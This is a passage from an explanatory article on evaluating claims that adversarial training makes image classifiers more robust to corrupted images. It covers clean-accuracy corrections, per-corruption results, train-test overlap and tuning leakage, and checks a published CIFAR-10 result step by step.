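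If the adversarially trained network had kept 52% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, as the standard network did, it would have scored about 31.5%. Its lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for nearly 8 points of the 10-point gap between the networks, leaving a little over 2 to explain. Elsewhere the same paper gives the standard network's clean accuracy as 76.1%, but using that figure barely changes the result.

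The ratio and the fitted line can disagree, because using the ratio assumes that accuracy on corrupted images rises in proportion to clean accuracy. In standard networks it doesn't. AlexNet scores 56.5% on clean images and 21.1% on ImageNet-C, so it keeps only 37% of its clean accuracy. A straight line through AlexNet and the standard ResNet-50 predicts about 25% on ImageNet-C for a network with 60.5% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network scores 4 points above that, although by the ratio it looked slightly less robust than the standard one. Two networks of such different ages are a poor basis for a line, but the example shows that the choice of correction can change which network looks more robust.

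Ratios also make inaccurate models look more robust than they are. A classifier that gives the same answer to every picture keeps 100% of its clean accuracy, and Kireev and colleagues point out that it would also get a perfect relative mCE. To avoid this, Feuer and colleagues require a model to keep at least 90% of its ImageNet accuracy, and that accuracy must itself be at least 75%.

Someone choosing a network for a camera may still care most about raw accuracy, which on these corruptions is 39% for the standard ResNet-50 and 29% for the adversarially trained one. The corrected figures are more useful to a researcher who wants to know what the training changed, or whether recovering the lost clean accuracy would also close the gap on corrupted images.

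### What is inside the average?

Correcting for clean accuracy doesn't help if the result is still a single average. The table breaks down the share of clean accuracy that the same two ResNet-50s kept.

| Test images | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 61% | 10% |
| Low contrast | 52% | 13% |
| Gaussian noise | 39% | 34% |
| Brightness | 90% | 84% |
| Pixelation | 60% | 88% |
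| JPEG compression | 71% | 93% |
| All except fog and low contrast | 51% | 54% |

Without fog and low contrast, the adversarially trained network keeps slightly more of its accuracy than the standard one. It has two very large weaknesses and several strengths, but the overall figures of 52% and 48% make this look like a small general weakness.

Results also need to be reported separately for each severity. In Li, Hong and colleagues' experiments on noisy MNIST digits, the best ResNet-50s with ordinary training averaged 97.4% accuracy at the fourth of ten noise strengths, and the best using a method called SD averaged 97.8%. A test at that strength alone would show almost no difference. At the sixth strength, ordinary training had fallen to 54.8% and SD to 76.5%.

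### Did the training or tuning resemble the test?

Mintun and colleagues found that networks tend to do better on corruptions that resemble their training images. So the next step is to list every alteration used in training, including those a software library adds by default, and compare the list with the corruptions in the test. Kireev and colleagues, for example, switched off the random brightness and contrast changes in the library they used for perceptual adversarial training, because the test corruptions include both.

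Leaving the corruption used in training out of the test may not be enough. Kireev and colleagues note that a network trained on Gaussian noise also improves on other kinds of noise, so leaving out only Gaussian noise would still overstate how far the training generalises. Leaving out all the noise types can reverse the ranking of two methods, as it did for Gaussian noise training and AugMix on ImageNet-C.

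Tuning can leak information too. If a researcher trains networks at ten radii and reports the one that scores best on the test corruptions, that network will have won partly because it happened to suit those images. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that they and several earlier groups chose their settings this way, and that using a separate validation set is more rigorous. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions can serve as one.

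None of those four corruptions is much like fog or low contrast, where adversarial training is weakest, so a radius that does well on the four could still do badly there. A researcher who expects fog could tune on a different kind of haze and keep the benchmark's fog for the final test.

Another precaution is to change the photographs as well as the corruptions. Yang, Shi and colleagues applied the 15 standard corruptions to ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set, and used the result alongside the newer corruption sets. A method that had merely adapted to the original test photographs should do worse on the new ones.

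### Does the gain extend to changes nobody trained for?

The last check is to test the model on attacks and distribution shifts not used in training or tuning, because robustness to one attack often doesn't transfer to another. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* cites a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that, in one simple classification task, robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations doesn't transfer to rotations and translations, or vice versa.

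The same paper says its results contradict those of Kang and colleagues, who found that training against pixel attacks on 100 ImageNet categories also improved resistance to elastic distortion and JPEG compression. In the paper's own tests on full ImageNet, adversarially trained networks gained little or nothing on elastic distortion. But according to Kireev and colleagues, Kang's group used distortions optimised to fool the network, while ImageNet-C applies them at random. The two results may therefore measure different things, worst-case robustness in Kang's tests and average robustness in the paper's.

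A fair baseline matters as much as a new test. If the adversarially trained network gets extra training images or a longer search for good settings, the standard network should get the same. RobustBench marks entries that used extra data because such data improves both clean and adversarial accuracy. Each method also needs several training runs from different random starting points, because a gain of half a percentage point in a single run may be luck.

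### A published claim, step by step

Kireev and colleagues claimed that adversarial training improves accuracy on common corruptions if the perturbation radius is well chosen. Their ResNet-18 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 averaged 83.4% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 74.6% for standard training. The claim passes some of the five checks but not others.

1. On the attack, it passes. Gradient masking can't inflate accuracy on fixed corrupted images. The network also resisted a 100-step attack with five restarts much better than the standard one did, and its large gain in Gaussian noise satisfies the noise check.
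2. On clean accuracy, it passes easily. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points while corruption accuracy rose, so the share kept went from 78% to 89%. Lower clean accuracy can't explain a gain.
3. On individual corruptions, the verdict is mixed. The average gain grows with severity, from 3.5 points at the mildest level to 13.9 at the harshest. But the network is 11 points worse than the standard one in fog and 13 points worse in low contrast.
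4. On overlap and tuning, it passes, but the gain looks smaller. The researchers used only mirroring and cropping as augmentation, and the four extra corruptions led them to the same radius as the test corruptions had. However, adversarial perturbations are themselves a kind of pixel noise, and the three noise types account for about two thirds of the gain. On the other 12 corruptions the average rises by only 3.7 points, from 80.1% to 83.8%.
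5. On new conditions, the evidence is incomplete. The result holds in a larger network, a Wide ResNet, where accuracy rose from 75.6% to 85.5%. But the researchers repeated training from different starting points only for their own variant, RLAT. Adversarial training also took 1.3 hours against 0.8 for standard training, though it seems unlikely that another half hour would have gained the standard network nearly nine points.

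The claim is much weaker for larger photographs. The gain on ImageNet-100-C was only 0.9 points, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of that might be chance. Kireev and colleagues also tested the same networks on other shifts, using the ImageNet-100 categories.

| Training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.9% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 5.0% | 33.2% | 18.1% |
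| ℓ2 adversarial | 5.5% | 33.2% | 17.7% |
| RLAT | 6.3% | 33.1% | 17.7% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R barely changed, and the changes on ImageNet-A were all less than a point. The small gain on stylised pictures fits the evidence that adversarially trained networks depend less on texture. Kireev and colleagues chose the radii to suit corruptions. They note that choosing them for each new test set would have given better results, but that would have defeated the purpose of testing on unfamiliar shifts.

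The claim therefore holds for CIFAR-10 networks on most of the benchmark's corruptions, but there is little evidence of any wider benefit.

### Can a list of tests ever be enough?

A sceptic could accept all five checks and still object that no finite set of tests can establish general robustness. Images can change in endless ways, and robustness to one change may be weak evidence of robustness to another. Li, Hong and colleagues found that CLIP models could adapt to a new task with near-perfect accuracy, yet lose a disproportionate amount of that accuracy under a very mild shift of a kind that was rare in their original training data.

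The objection is correct, and it applies to mathematical guarantees too. A guarantee covers only the changes someone has specified, and even these may include changes that should alter the label, as the MNIST example in an earlier section showed. Tests can refute a general claim, as the fog results did for adversarial training, or support a narrower one that other researchers can check, such as "more accurate than a standard network on noise and glass blur at these severities". Success on a change very unlike anything in training is better evidence than success on another kind of noise.

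The opposite worry is that any method will fail if it is tested enough. ImageNet-C alone has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and a network that is slightly less accurate on clean images will probably lose a little on several of them. It helps to decide beforehand which conditions matter and how large a loss would count, allowing for clean accuracy and for differences between training runs. By that standard, the loss in fog counts against Kireev's CIFAR-10 network, but its slight loss on brightened images does not.
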